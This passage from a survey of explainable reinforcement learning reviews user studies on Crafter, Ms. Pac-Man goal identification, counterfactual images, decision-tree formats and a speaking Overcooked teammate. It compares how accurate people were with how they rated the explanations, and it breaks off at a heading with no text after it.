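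Many people know Minecraft, so the researchers swapped the pictures. Trees became rocks, zombies became ducks and the diamond became an electric torch. This made it harder to guess the answers from general knowledge. Some of the 96 participants made up stories to fill the gaps, and one suggested that the ducks were evil robots.

| Explanation | Correct before the explanation | Correct at a later decision |
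|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 34% |
| Jade's value for each option | 28% | 28% |
| Experiential | 41% | 72% |

This time the experiential group did significantly better than the other two groups. It also made fewer errors when ranking the factors that mattered at the first decision, but the explanation of that decision had already listed those factors, so the ranking partly tested memory. The prediction task is better evidence, although the explanation had also mentioned some of what Jade would do next.

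The experiential explanations did little to increase satisfaction. The experiential group gave the highest average ratings except for trust, but the only significant difference was on sufficient detail. Even that result is unclear, because the text describes the experiential explanations as more detailed, but their published average is lower (3.33 against 4.06). One participant who answered every question correctly still complained of not knowing Jade's goal. People wanted to know the rules of the game and Jade's overall strategy, which a list of influences leaves out.

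The Crafter predictors also passed what looks like a stricter test of faithfulness. Their values, added together with penalties subtracted, differed from the agent's own estimate of future reward by an average of only 3.1 per cent over nine runs. Unlike the grid-world predictors, they were trained with the same learning method and discount factor as the agent. That method estimates future reward from the behaviour in the recorded games, so each predictor probably learned its share of the reward the agent expected. Those shares should add up to the agent's total, so the close match is a good check on the training. It is less informative about individual choices, and the combined predictors matched only 73 per cent of the agent's actions.

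Crafter is still a small game with a simulator. In August 2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* noted that researchers had so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Complete explanations against contrastive ones

Experiential explanations are contrastive, since they compare the agent's route with the user's. To test whether the contrast itself helps, researchers have to compare contrastive explanations with full descriptions of the same policy. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, made this comparison using a maze and two characters.

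Participants first memorised how Alice moves. She goes up in the lower half of the maze, goes down in the upper half, and stays still if something blocks her way. They then used a decision tree to predict the moves of another character, Bob. In the complete version, every branch ended in one of Bob's actions. In the contrastive version, some branches ended in "same as Alice", so the tree gave an action only where Bob differed from her.

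Both trees reproduced Bob's policy in at least 99 per cent of the states tested. The policies were random rules written for the experiment, not learned through reinforcement learning. Short trees had four or five endings and long ones had nine or ten. Each of the 51 participants used both kinds of tree at every combination of lengths.

| Length of the trees | Response time | Rated difficulty | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree |
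|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both short | No significant difference | Complete easier | 86% | 80% |
| Complete shorter | Complete faster | Complete easier | 83% | 72% |
| Both long | Complete faster | No significant difference | 90% | 80% |
| Contrastive shorter | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% | 92% |

None of the differences in user accuracy was significant. The complete tree did better on speed or difficulty whenever it was as short as the contrastive tree or shorter, and it did no worse when it was longer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the contrastive trees were harder because people had to keep Alice's rule in mind. Nearly everyone could recall the rule, so the difficulty probably came from applying it, which added a step to each answer.

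The participants were probably better than most people at reading such trees, since the researchers had excluded 36 of the original 87 for failing the practice questions. The researchers expect that contrasts might work better than complete trees when the trees are much larger and would not fit on a screen.

### Whether people need contrasts

Miller holds that an explanation limited to the difference is easier to use than a full account. The maze results count against this as a general rule, because the contrastive tree gave no significant advantage even when it was half as long.

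The results don't affect Miller's other claim, that people who ask why have an alternative in mind, because nobody in the experiment asked a why-question. Participants had to say what Bob would do, and a complete rule for Bob suits that task. The researchers also supplied the contrast, Alice's behaviour, whereas someone who asks why the robot didn't go up already has the other route in mind and doesn't have to memorise it.

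In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) provide better evidence about the alternatives people have in mind. They gave 200 people 15 short scenarios, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room that also has air conditioning. One group chose what a person asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had meant. Three other groups judged what might happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, and what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead matched the chosen meanings best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for what might happen next and 0.62 for closeness.

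People therefore seem to work out the missing alternative after learning what happened. A program could not do this just by looking up the agent's second-best action. Alabdulkarim and colleagues avoid the problem by having the user name the other route, as Winikoff also recommends for agents with explicit goals. But Besch and Gerstenberg let people choose only among contrastive meanings, so their experiment can't show that every why-question has a contrastive meaning.

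The grid-world study gives another reason to doubt that contrast is what makes an explanation good. Its Q-value explanation was also contrastive, giving one number for up and another for down. People found it much less understandable than the sentence about blue obstacles, which made the same comparison in terms of what was at stake. In the earlier pilot by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 people chose between explanations of an agent avoiding traps and a monster. They tended to prefer a lot of information to a little, and explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of a single action, although a single action in such a simple world may have been too obvious to need explaining.

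A contrast makes clear which question the explainer should answer. Whether the answer helps depends on its content and on how much work the reader must do to use it.

### Chances of success instead of Q-values

A simpler way to answer "why not the other way?" is to give the chance of success for each option. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) tested this with four robot tasks, such as crossing a set of rooms to reach a table. One version of the robot's explanation for moving right gave the action's Q-value, 0.621, and the other gave its probability of reaching the table, 89.7 per cent.

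The team analysed answers from 183 people, who each rated eight explanations from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful). For each explanation, they saw either the Q-value or the probability, chosen at random. Some explanations covered only the robot's own action, while others compared it with an action the questioner had named.

| Average usefulness (0 to 10) | Non-experts (84) | Experts (22) |
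|---|---|---|
| Q-value, one action | 1.38 | 7.41 |
| Q-value, two actions compared | 2.50 | 7.26 |
| Probability, one action | 7.25 | 8.58 |
| Probability, two actions compared | 7.88 | 8.15 |

Overall, non-experts rated the probabilities at 7.56 and the Q-values at 1.94. Experts, who had rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 8 or more out of 10, found both useful. The published significance tests compare each set of ratings with the middle of the scale, not with the other set, but a gap of more than five points among 84 people is unlikely to be due to chance.

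The effect of the comparison is much less certain. Non-experts rated explanations that compared two actions 0.6 to 1.1 points higher, and experts rated them slightly lower. The team did not test these differences. The two kinds of explanation also concerned different moves, so the situations could account for the differences. Replacing the Q-value with a probability changed non-experts' ratings far more than adding a comparison did.

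The study collected only ratings and didn't ask participants to predict what the robot would do or decide whether to rely on it. That matters because *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found no significant difference in satisfaction between empty explanations and ones people could act on. People may find a percentage useful because it is easy to read, whether or not it is right.

It may well be wrong, depending on how the robot calculates it. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, describe three methods:

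- **Memory:** the robot counts how often it took the action in that state during training, and on what share of those occasions it went on to succeed.
- **Learning:** a separate estimate of success improves alongside the Q-values.
- **Introspection:** a formula converts the Q-value into a probability.

The memory method includes early attempts, when the robot was still acting largely at random, so it can understate the chances of the trained robot. The learning method updates its estimate P with

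P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α[φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

Here φ signals success at the end of the task. This is close to an influence predictor whose only reward is for success. But it has no discount, and because a′ is the action the robot actually takes next, it estimates what the robot will achieve rather than what it could achieve.

Introspection needs no extra memory, but it is the least trustworthy of the three. Its formula is

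P ≈ ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

where R is the total reward for finishing the task, and the program limits the result to between 0 and 1. With Q at 0.621 and R at 1, this gives the 89.7 per cent in the robot's explanation. Now take a robot that is certain to reach a goal worth 1 point in five moves, with γ at 0.9. Its Q-value is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, and the formula gives a 91 per cent chance of success. The missing 9 per cent comes entirely from the delay. In their simulated tasks, Cruz and colleagues found that the learning and introspection methods agreed closely with the memory method, but such agreement depends on how rewards and delays happen to be arranged.

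Even a correct probability leaves out what might go wrong. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied this with general-purpose robots that attempt household tasks on request. In their example, a robot is asked to put a vase on a shelf. If the success rate is low, the owner knows to supervise, and a warning that the robot may drop the vase lets them get ready to catch it.

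In their online study, 101 people judged robots on 16 tasks, given different combinations of success rates and descriptions of likely failures, either for the task itself or for a similar one. Every type of information made people feel significantly better able to assess the robot, and success rates had a larger effect than descriptions of failures. Participants wanted both records of past attempts and the robot's own estimate for a new task. The estimates they saw were real test results labelled as estimates, so the study does not show how people would respond to a robot that misjudged its chances.

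## Ms. Pac-Man: can people tell which goal the agent pursues?

Most of the experiments so far asked people to predict an agent's next action or route. People can do that correctly without knowing the agent's goal, since a move to the left may bring it closer to a pill or further from a ghost. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each for a different reward. They explained the agents' decisions in four ways and asked 100 people to name the goal.

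### Four goals and four explanations

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and each ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

The last agent earns the most reward by dying quickly. Towers and colleagues included it because people who debug agents also need to recognise behaviour that no sensible player would choose. The researchers set the rewards, so they knew the correct answer to every question.

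They compared these explanations:

- **Training clip:** a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during its training.
- **Reward forecast:** a chart and a short text giving the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps.
- **Next action:** a sentence naming the action the agent will take next.
- **Saliency map:** an image highlighting the parts of the screen that most influence the next action.

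The team took 20 screens from the game and explained each one for all four agents, so participants could not infer the goal from the screen alone. Every participant saw all four types of explanation and answered four questions about each, rating their confidence in each answer. After each type, they also rated their overall confidence, how easy it was to identify the goal, and how well the explanation helped them understand it.

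### How the reward forecast works

The forecast builds on the 2024 method by Towers and colleagues that split a drone's Q-value into a list of rewards. For Atari games such as Ms. Pac-Man, the network has 41 outputs for each action, one for each of the next 40 rewards and one for all later rewards. The outputs add up to the Q-value, so the agent can choose its actions as before.

Let qᵢ be the discounted reward that the agent expects i steps from now. After each step in training, the program moves the forecasts towards these targets:

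q₀(s, a) → r

qᵢ(s, a) → γqᵢ₋₁(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received and a′ is the best action in the next state s′. A reward that is five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move, so the program corrects the five-step forecast using the next state's four-step forecast. It corrects the final output, which covers the distant future, using the last two outputs for the next state.

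The 2024 paper reports that agents retrained this way in three games scored about as well as the originals. The Ms. Pac-Man agent predicted that a reward would come roughly every three steps, and its predictions of the timing were fairly certain for the first 25 steps.

The four goals in the survey should produce different charts. An agent trained to survive expects 0.5 at every step, so its chart is a flat line. One trained to eat dots expects frequent spikes, and one trained to eat pills and ghosts expects fewer of them. The agent trained to lose a life expects −0.5 at each step until it dies.

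### Accuracy and ratings

| Explanation | Correct goal | Understanding (1 to 5) | Ease (1 to 5) | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training clip | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 | 3.48 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 | 2.94 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 | 3.25 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 | 2.98 |

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, and only the training clips did clearly better than that for all four goals. If 100 people guessed four times each, about 68 would get at least one answer right and about 5 would get three or four right. The numbers were 67 and 5 with saliency maps, 72 and 8 with the next-action sentence, and 91 and 44 with training clips.

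The reward forecast came second in accuracy but last in every rating. The next-action sentence was rated only 0.06 points below the training clip for understanding, although people's accuracy with it was 24 percentage points lower. The ratings identified the best explanation, but a researcher who relied only on them would have ranked the next-action sentence a close second and missed that people who read it did little better than guessing.

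In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) had suggested using such a sentence as a "no explanation" baseline, to check whether real explanations add anything. People may have rated it highly because it is easy to read and they confused understanding the sentence with understanding the agent. This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who can use a zip, for example, think they know how it works. The forecast, by contrast, makes sense only to someone who knows what a reward is.

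Participants were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about the next-action sentence, but only 28 per cent of those 220 were right. Of the 48 "very confident" answers, 10 (20.8 per cent) were right. Towers and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but this depends on the few answers at the two extremes of confidence. Accuracy stayed between 28.6 and 29.7 per cent across the three middle levels, so confidence probably had no bearing on accuracy.

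Confidence matched accuracy better when people saw training clips. Accuracy rose from 31 per cent for "unconfident" answers to 60 per cent for "very confident" ones, excluding five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were right. People could partly judge when they knew the answer, but only if the explanation had helped them find it.

### Why some goals were easier to recognise

People shown the reward forecast were right 50.5 per cent of the time about the agent trained to lose a life, but only about 30 per cent of the time, on average, about the other three. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus sign. To tell the other goals apart, they had to match the size and frequency of the rewards in the chart to each goal, which most participants evidently could not do.

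With training clips, people were best at identifying the agent that ate pills and ghosts (69.3 per cent correct) and worst at identifying the one that ate dots (40.5 per cent). More people mistook the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost agent than identified it correctly. The two strategies overlap, since an agent on its way to a power pill also eats dots.

Narayan found that people learn a robot's policy mainly by reasoning about costs. A clip may help because it contains evidence about costs, such as whether the agent takes a detour to avoid a ghost.

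The next-action sentence did best for the agent trained to survive, at 46.5 per cent. Part of this success came from people's tendency to choose "survive" whichever agent they were judging, which they did in 144 of their 400 answers. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was surviving or eating dots rather than trying to die. This can't be the whole reason, because people chose "lose a life" more often than "eat power pills and ghosts", by 86 answers to 59.

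With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. When the agent was trained to die, for example, people answered that it was eating dots 37 times out of 100. Towers and colleagues explain that people look at the highlighted objects and work out which goal would make those objects important to a human player. If the network uses the objects differently, many people will make the same mistake. A highlighted ghost, for instance, fits both an agent that runs away from ghosts and one that runs into them. Overall accuracy was below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but the difference was small enough that it could be chance.

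### Limits of the test

With only four questions per method, each person's score is imprecise, and a single careless mistake changes it by 25 percentage points. Towers and colleagues would ask more questions next time, perhaps about fewer methods. They checked at the start that people understood the task and each type of explanation, but included no attention checks afterwards. People who spent longer on the questions tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.325. The team calls this relationship weak, but with 100 participants it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it could mean that some people rushed.

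The task was also unfamiliar. Several people said they found the survey or the explanations confusing, and the median participant spent only 14 minutes on the whole survey, including learning about four kinds of explanation. This probably hurt the reward forecast most, so the result may partly reflect how well the researchers introduced the forecast.

The agents did not always play well. The "correct" answer was the reward an agent had trained on, which was not necessarily what it had learned to pursue. If an agent trained to survive ran into a ghost, even an accurate clip could make it look as if it were trying to get caught, and a viewer's reasonable answer would count as an error.

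The comparison between methods was also uneven. Towers and colleagues conclude that the two explanations designed to cover the future did better than the two about the next action. But the clip was the only video and covered many moves, so its advantage may have come from the format. The team had developed both forward-looking methods itself, and a question about long-term goals suits them. A saliency map could still help answer other questions, such as whether a particular object influences an agent's actions.

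### Counterfactual images that helped but did not please

An earlier experiment found the opposite mismatch between ratings and accuracy. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) explained Pac-Man agents with *counterfactual images*, which are screenshots altered so that the agent would choose a different action. In one example, the agent does not take the shortest path to a pill. It does take that path in an altered image without one of the ghosts, which suggests that it had been avoiding the ghost.

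The method uses a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. A generator makes images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The process has four steps:

1. A program records screens from the agent's games and sorts them by the action the agent chose.
2. The generator practises changing a screen from one group, such as "left", into one that would fit another group, such as "right".
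3. Training penalises images that look unrealistic, do not fit the new action, or cannot be changed back into the original screen.
4. To explain a decision, the program shows the original screen with a slider, which gradually turns it into the altered one.

The training minimises

loss = realism error + action error + 10 × reconstruction error

The large weight on reconstruction discourages the generator from changing things that do not affect the action.

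Huber and colleagues checked the images by feeding them back to three Pac-Man agents. The agents took the intended action only 46 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 28 per cent with images from an older method. About half of the new images therefore misrepresented what the agent would have done.

The images nevertheless helped people. In a study, 81 participants each saw five important screens from each of the three agents, trained on different rewards, and picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. They averaged 0.80 out of 3 without altered images, 1.18 with the older method's images and 1.65 with the new ones. The new images did significantly better than both alternatives. The advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers excluded seven of the 30 people recruited for the new images and nobody from the group without altered images. One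 reason for exclusion was not looking at any of the altered images.

Participants were less satisfied when they saw altered images. Satisfaction with this task averaged 3.77 out of 5 without the images and 3.20 with the older method's images. A one-sided test of whether the new images raised satisfaction above the level without images gave a p-value of .996, so close to 1 that the ratings clearly went in the other direction. Some participants complained about visual glitches, and Huber and colleagues suggest that the images also took extra effort to interpret. Neither kind of image helped participants choose which agent should play for them when the goal was to survive longer or score more points.

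Towers and colleagues cite this experiment as part of a pattern in which people perform poorly but feel confident. The satisfaction results suggest something different, because the images improved people's answers but did not satisfy them. A useful explanation can therefore score low on a satisfaction questionnaire, just as a useless one can score high.

### Testing what people can do

Many researchers don't involve users at all. Towers and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Stephanie Milani and others in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study. Gyevnar and Towers argue that the studies that do exist rely too much on ratings, and that researchers should measure what an explanation enables people to do. They compare several tasks for people who debug agents:

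| What people have to identify | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's next action | Works in almost any setting | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about long plans |
| Its overall goal | Easy to score | Requires several agents with different rewards |
| Its next sub-goal | Suits long tasks | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| A change that would alter its action | Easy to check | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |

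Each task is unsuitable for testing some explanations. For example, asking people to predict the agent's next action is pointless if the explanation names that action. Gyevnar and Towers would also keep ratings, because they may show whether people are likely to adopt an explanation. Comparing ratings with test results can reveal explanations that leave people confident but wrong.

The chess experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* supports testing people instead of relying only on their ratings. Some players received empty explanations, such as that a move was "the most advantageous", while others received useful ones, such as that it attacked the king and rook at once. Players given empty explanations had the highest average score in practice but the lowest in the later test, which had no explanations. This drop was not visible in the ratings. However, players given useful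 explanations did not do significantly better on the test than those given none.

Researchers still use ratings as evidence that explanations work. Zhang and colleagues concluded from high ratings that players found the causal graphs highly effective. *ReShap* (2026) combines a prediction task with what it calls a trust calibration task, in which people watch agents play and rate how much they trust each one's decisions. These ratings measure trust, but researchers can tell whether that trust is calibrated only if they also compare the ratings with how often each agent is right.

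### The case for computed measures

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, want evaluation to depend less on people. They argue that user studies are hard to scale and give inconsistent results across groups of users. They propose a program that learns short logical rules from an agent's recorded choices, then calculates several measures from those rules. In the rules learned for a simulated car at a junction, the car's speed depended mainly on its distance from other vehicles crossing its path.

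One of the measures, the *activation rate*, is the share of the agent's choices that the rules reproduce. For an action a, it is

activation rate = (times the agent took a and the rules gave a) / (times the agent took a)

In a simulated warehouse, the overall rate rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent. The rate for loading shelves rose considerably, while the rates for movements hardly changed. The agents' total reward did not show this difference. Researchers would have needed a new study at every stage to follow training this closely with people.

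But a rate of 30 per cent also means the rules missed most of what the agents did. Even a high rate would not by itself show that the rules were useful, because a set of rules that allowed every action in every situation would score 100 per cent.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) make a stronger argument from scale in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They produced about 40,000 simplified policies, far more than they could have tested on people. To compare policies of different kinds, they rewrote them as plain step-by-step code. They used running time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and file size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. They report conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which had found decision trees easier to understand than neural networks.

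These measures estimate how much work it takes to read a policy, not what the reader learns from it. In the Ms. Pac-Man survey, the next-action sentence took very little work to read, but people learned almost nothing from it about the agent's goal.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared computed measures of explanations with people's ratings. They asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactual explanations of classifiers, such as one that predicts whether a mushroom is poisonous. They calculated seven common measures for each explanation, including how many features it changed. Only one measure correlated significantly with overall quality ratings (0.307), and the other correlations were below 0.1. People preferred fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom explanations but more informative explanations for a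 classifier of obesity levels. Combining the measures did not reliably predict the ratings either.

The study by Liedeker and colleagues is good evidence that computed measures cannot replace questionnaires, though it was only large enough to detect strong relationships. It doesn't show that computed measures fail to predict understanding, because it compared them with ratings, which predicted accuracy poorly in the Ms. Pac-Man survey. A more relevant study would compare computed measures with user accuracy.

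Veronese and colleagues' complaint about subjectivity applies much more to ratings than to goal identification, which has a right answer. Their complaint about scale applies to both, since Towers and colleagues paid 100 participants and still got only four answers per person for each method. Veronese and colleagues leave combining their measures with user studies to future work, but Huber and colleagues had already evaluated the counterfactual images with both a computed check and a user study. Participants could not run the agent on the images, so only the computed check could show that about half of them were wrong about the agent. The user study was needed to show that the images still helped people recognise what mattered to each agent.

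## Decision trees and talking teammates: how the user and the task change the result

Computed measures such as file size give a policy the same score for every reader, but a diagram that helps a programmer at a desk may not help a passenger, or a programmer who is busy with something else. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) gave 231 people the same driving policy in different forms to test how format and experience affect understanding.

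### One driving policy in four formats

In a policy written as a decision tree, each branch of yes-or-no questions ends in an action. An invented tree for a car on a motorway might be:

1. Is the gap to the car ahead more than 20 metres? If so, keep the current speed.
2. If not, is the left lane clear? If so, move left. Otherwise, slow down.

The tree in the study was three questions deep, with eight endings. Each participant saw it in one of four formats:

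- **Tree:** a diagram of the questions and actions.
- **Basic text:** a paragraph that a program generated from the tree.
- **Simplified text:** the same rules in plainer words, with indentation.
- **Program:** the rules as if-else statements, similar to computer code.

Reinforcement learning can produce a tree directly, without first training a neural network for the tree to imitate. The difficulty is that training works by small adjustments, and a yes-or-no question has nothing between its two answers. A *differentiable decision tree* therefore uses soft questions during training. For the gap x to the car ahead, the weight on "yes" could be

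p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c)))

where c is the threshold, here 20 metres, and k sets how sharply the answer changes around it. Training adjusts these numbers gradually, and a program then rounds each soft answer to a plain yes or no. The rounded tree can control the car itself, so it describes the actual policy. For this experiment, however, the researchers took their tree from a collection of 200 driving policies that people had specified, so participants were not reading something learned by trial and error.

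Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, such as moving right and speeding up. After each prediction they rated their confidence. They then answered the same four questions again with the explanation in front of them. The main score was

score = Σ cₐδₐ − Σ c_bδ_b

Here δ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, c is confidence from 0.2 to 1, and the letters a and b stand for after and before the explanation. Someone who went from a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 to a correct one with confidence 0.8 gained 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 points.

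The tree led to the best predictions. People who had it answered about 1.1 more of the four questions correctly than people with the basic text, and about 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. Scores were 2.5 points higher with the tree, and 1.4 points higher with the program, than with the simplified text.

People rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program. The plainer wording seems to have improved the text's ratings, but people who read the simplified version made no better predictions than those who read the basic one. They found the tree about as easy to use as either text, and the program the hardest to use. The format made no significant difference to trust.

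### Programming experience and a crash

The simplified text compared more favourably with the tree and the program among people with little computer science experience, and the text formats did relatively worse as experience increased. This is a relative comparison, so beginners may still have predicted no better with text than with the tree. The finding also rests on a small group, because only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience, and they rated it themselves.

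Ratings shifted in the same direction, with more experienced people seeing less of an advantage in text over the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task, and Tambwekar and Gombolay report that people with little or no programming experience often found it discouraging.

Whether people described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference to their predictions or ratings. One participant ignored the text, saying they were better with visual learning. Designers therefore have little reason to expect that letting people choose a format based on how they think they learn would improve understanding.

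Half the opening videos ended with the car reaching a finish line and half with it crashing into another car, although the same policy drove the car in both. People who saw the car succeed had a more positive attitude to it. For example, they agreed more strongly that using it was a good idea. Seeing the crash did not significantly affect how useful or easy to use people found the explanation, or how well they predicted what the car would do.

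People were arguably right to let a crash change their attitude to the car, since a crash is evidence of how well it drives. Those who saw the car succeed got a misleading impression, because their car was just as capable of crashing. None of the four explanations removed this difference in attitude, even though each contained the complete policy.

### Explanations while people are busy

Participants in the driving study could take their time reading the decision tree. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, studied people who had to read one while working with the agent. In their version of the building game Minecraft, a person and a robot had to complete a house of 89 objects as quickly as possible. The robot gathered materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build the house.

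The researchers designed the robot's policy by hand as two small decision trees, each with four endings. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that to choose the robot's action. The researchers compared giving no explanation, a short status phrase with only the trees' current outputs, and the full trees with the active branches highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game without playing it. Every two minutes the screen went blank and they answered questions. Explanations helped them understand how the robot made decisions and predict what it would do, but didn't help them notice what was currently happening, which they could already see on the screen.

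In the second experiment, people played alongside the robot. Beginners did better with the status phrase but not with the full trees. A tree had only four endings, about as few as a useful tree can have, but it was still too much for beginners to read while they were building. Skilled players did worse when they had explanations. Paleja and colleagues conclude that attending to the explanations hurt these players more than knowing more about the robot helped them.

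Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence of this demand on attention. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) had 13 people play a rescue game with and without a language model that gave directions in a chat window. With the directions, people scored more points and rescued more victims per step, but they did not rescue significantly more victims in total, and they spent more of their time looking at the chat. Those who had done better on earlier tests of attention kept checking the advice against the map, while the others relied on the advice more passively. The directions were advice rather than explanations, but people would also have to spend time looking at the chat to read explanations there.

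### A kitchen partner that announces its next step

Speech might avoid this competition, since people can listen without looking away. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested this with Overcooked-AI, a game where a person and an agent make and serve onion soup in a cramped kitchen. Unlike the Minecraft robot, this agent had learned its policy.

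The policy has two levels. A high-level part, the manager, chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving the soup. A low-level part, the worker, chooses the individual moves that carry it out. With o for what the agent observes and z for the subtask, the two steps are

z = manager(o), then a = worker(o, z)

Designers defined the subtasks before training, so each has a name. To produce a statement of intent, a program puts the name of z into a template such as "Now I'll [subtask]". The statement is faithful in an important respect, because the worker uses the same z to choose its moves. However, it does not explain why the manager, itself a neural network, chose z.

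The manager makes a new choice at every time step, ten times a second, and often changes it. When the researchers displayed every choice in a pilot study, players could not keep up. The final system produced a statement only in four situations:

- The person was standing in the agent's way.
- The subtask was essential to finishing a soup.
- The agent had travelled a certain distance since its last statement.
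- The manager had switched to a different subtask.

Statements were at least six seconds apart. One group of players read them at the bottom of the screen, another heard a computer voice read the same words, and a third received no explanations. Everyone played four sessions of 80 seconds.

| | No explanation (14 people) | Text (14) | Speech (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average game score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
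| Improvement per session | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The groups that received explanations scored lower on average than those that did not, but the difference was not significant (p = .136). Most participants were experienced gamers (on average, they rated their familiarity with video games 8.1 out of 10), so the result is compatible with what Paleja and colleagues found for skilled players. The study had too few beginners to show whether explanations would have helped them.

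Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations, especially spoken ones, helped people adapt to the agent faster. The evidence for this is weak. Rates of improvement did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .151), or between everyone who received explanations and everyone who did not (p = .087).

The averages also suggest that the speech group improved faster only because it started lower, and that the two groups finished level. If each score is an average over the four sessions, the speech group's trend runs from about 99 points in the first session to 133 in the last, and the trend for the group without explanations runs from about 118 to 132. Perhaps the voice distracted people until they got used to it, or the speech group's ten members happened to include more slow starters.

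People who heard the explanations felt a significantly weaker working bond with the agent than either of the other groups. This result is firmer because it was the only one of 13 questionnaire measures that remained significant after a correction for running many tests. Mental demand was almost the same for speech and text, so extra effort probably doesn't explain the weaker bond.

Fernandes and Sardinha think broken promises were the cause. A teammate who says "I'll serve the soup" makes a small commitment that others plan around. The agent's statement was true when the program produced it, but the manager could choose a different task a tenth of a second later. One participant who read the text noticed that the agent would announce one task and then do another. These changes were easier to notice when a voice had just announced the plan.

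This account is plausible but untested. The quality of the computer voice depended on each participant's browser, and an unpleasant voice could also weaken the bond. Text may have done no harm mainly because people didn't read it; one player noticed the messages only in the last session. Comparing this agent with one that had to finish each subtask it announced would test the account directly.

Several players wanted the agent to do more than report its current subtask. One wanted to divide up the work in advance, and another thought the agent should say "Get out the way" instead of describing what it was trying to do. The agent had no basis for either, because it neither plans ahead nor models its partner's intentions. A program could easily generate such sentences, but they would not have described anything in the policy.

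### What an average can hide

Suppose an explanation raises beginners' scores by ten points and lowers skilled players' scores by ten. In a study with equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero, and a researcher who looks only at the average will conclude that the explanation does nothing. If most participants are beginners, the explanation will appear to help everyone. The Minecraft experiment found effects in opposite directions, so this is a practical risk.

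Average ratings have the same weakness. In the driving study, the program received poor ratings overall, but most of the raters had never studied computer science. The average barely reflects the opinions of the minority who had, and an engineer looking for a fault in the car would belong to that minority.

Tailoring explanations to each user, the obvious remedy, can also cause problems. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) reports a timed test in which 13 people used an AI assistant that adapted its answers to their expertise. They found that it took slightly less effort overall than the ordinary assistant but was more mentally demanding (5.31 against 5.00) and more frustrating. Mental demand rose more for non-experts, perhaps because the assistant gave them longer and slower answers. The group and the differences were small, but beginners do not necessarily need more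 explanation when time is limited.

Tailoring explanations to people's preferences would be riskier still, because most participants in the driving study would probably have received the text that helped them least. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe a later system that balanced what people liked against how well they performed. Its users wrongly followed the AI's advice significantly less often than when it considered only their preferences.

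When people read an explanation matters as much as who reads it. Reading one after a task only takes time, but someone who reads one during the task may also miss a pot boiling over or a car braking ahead. Researchers who test an explanation only on people who are sitting and watching will therefore miss some of the distraction it causes. It might be sensible for the Minecraft robot to show beginners a short status phrase during the game and offer the full trees afterwards to anyone who wants to study them.

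### Working out Ms. Pac-Man's moves by hand

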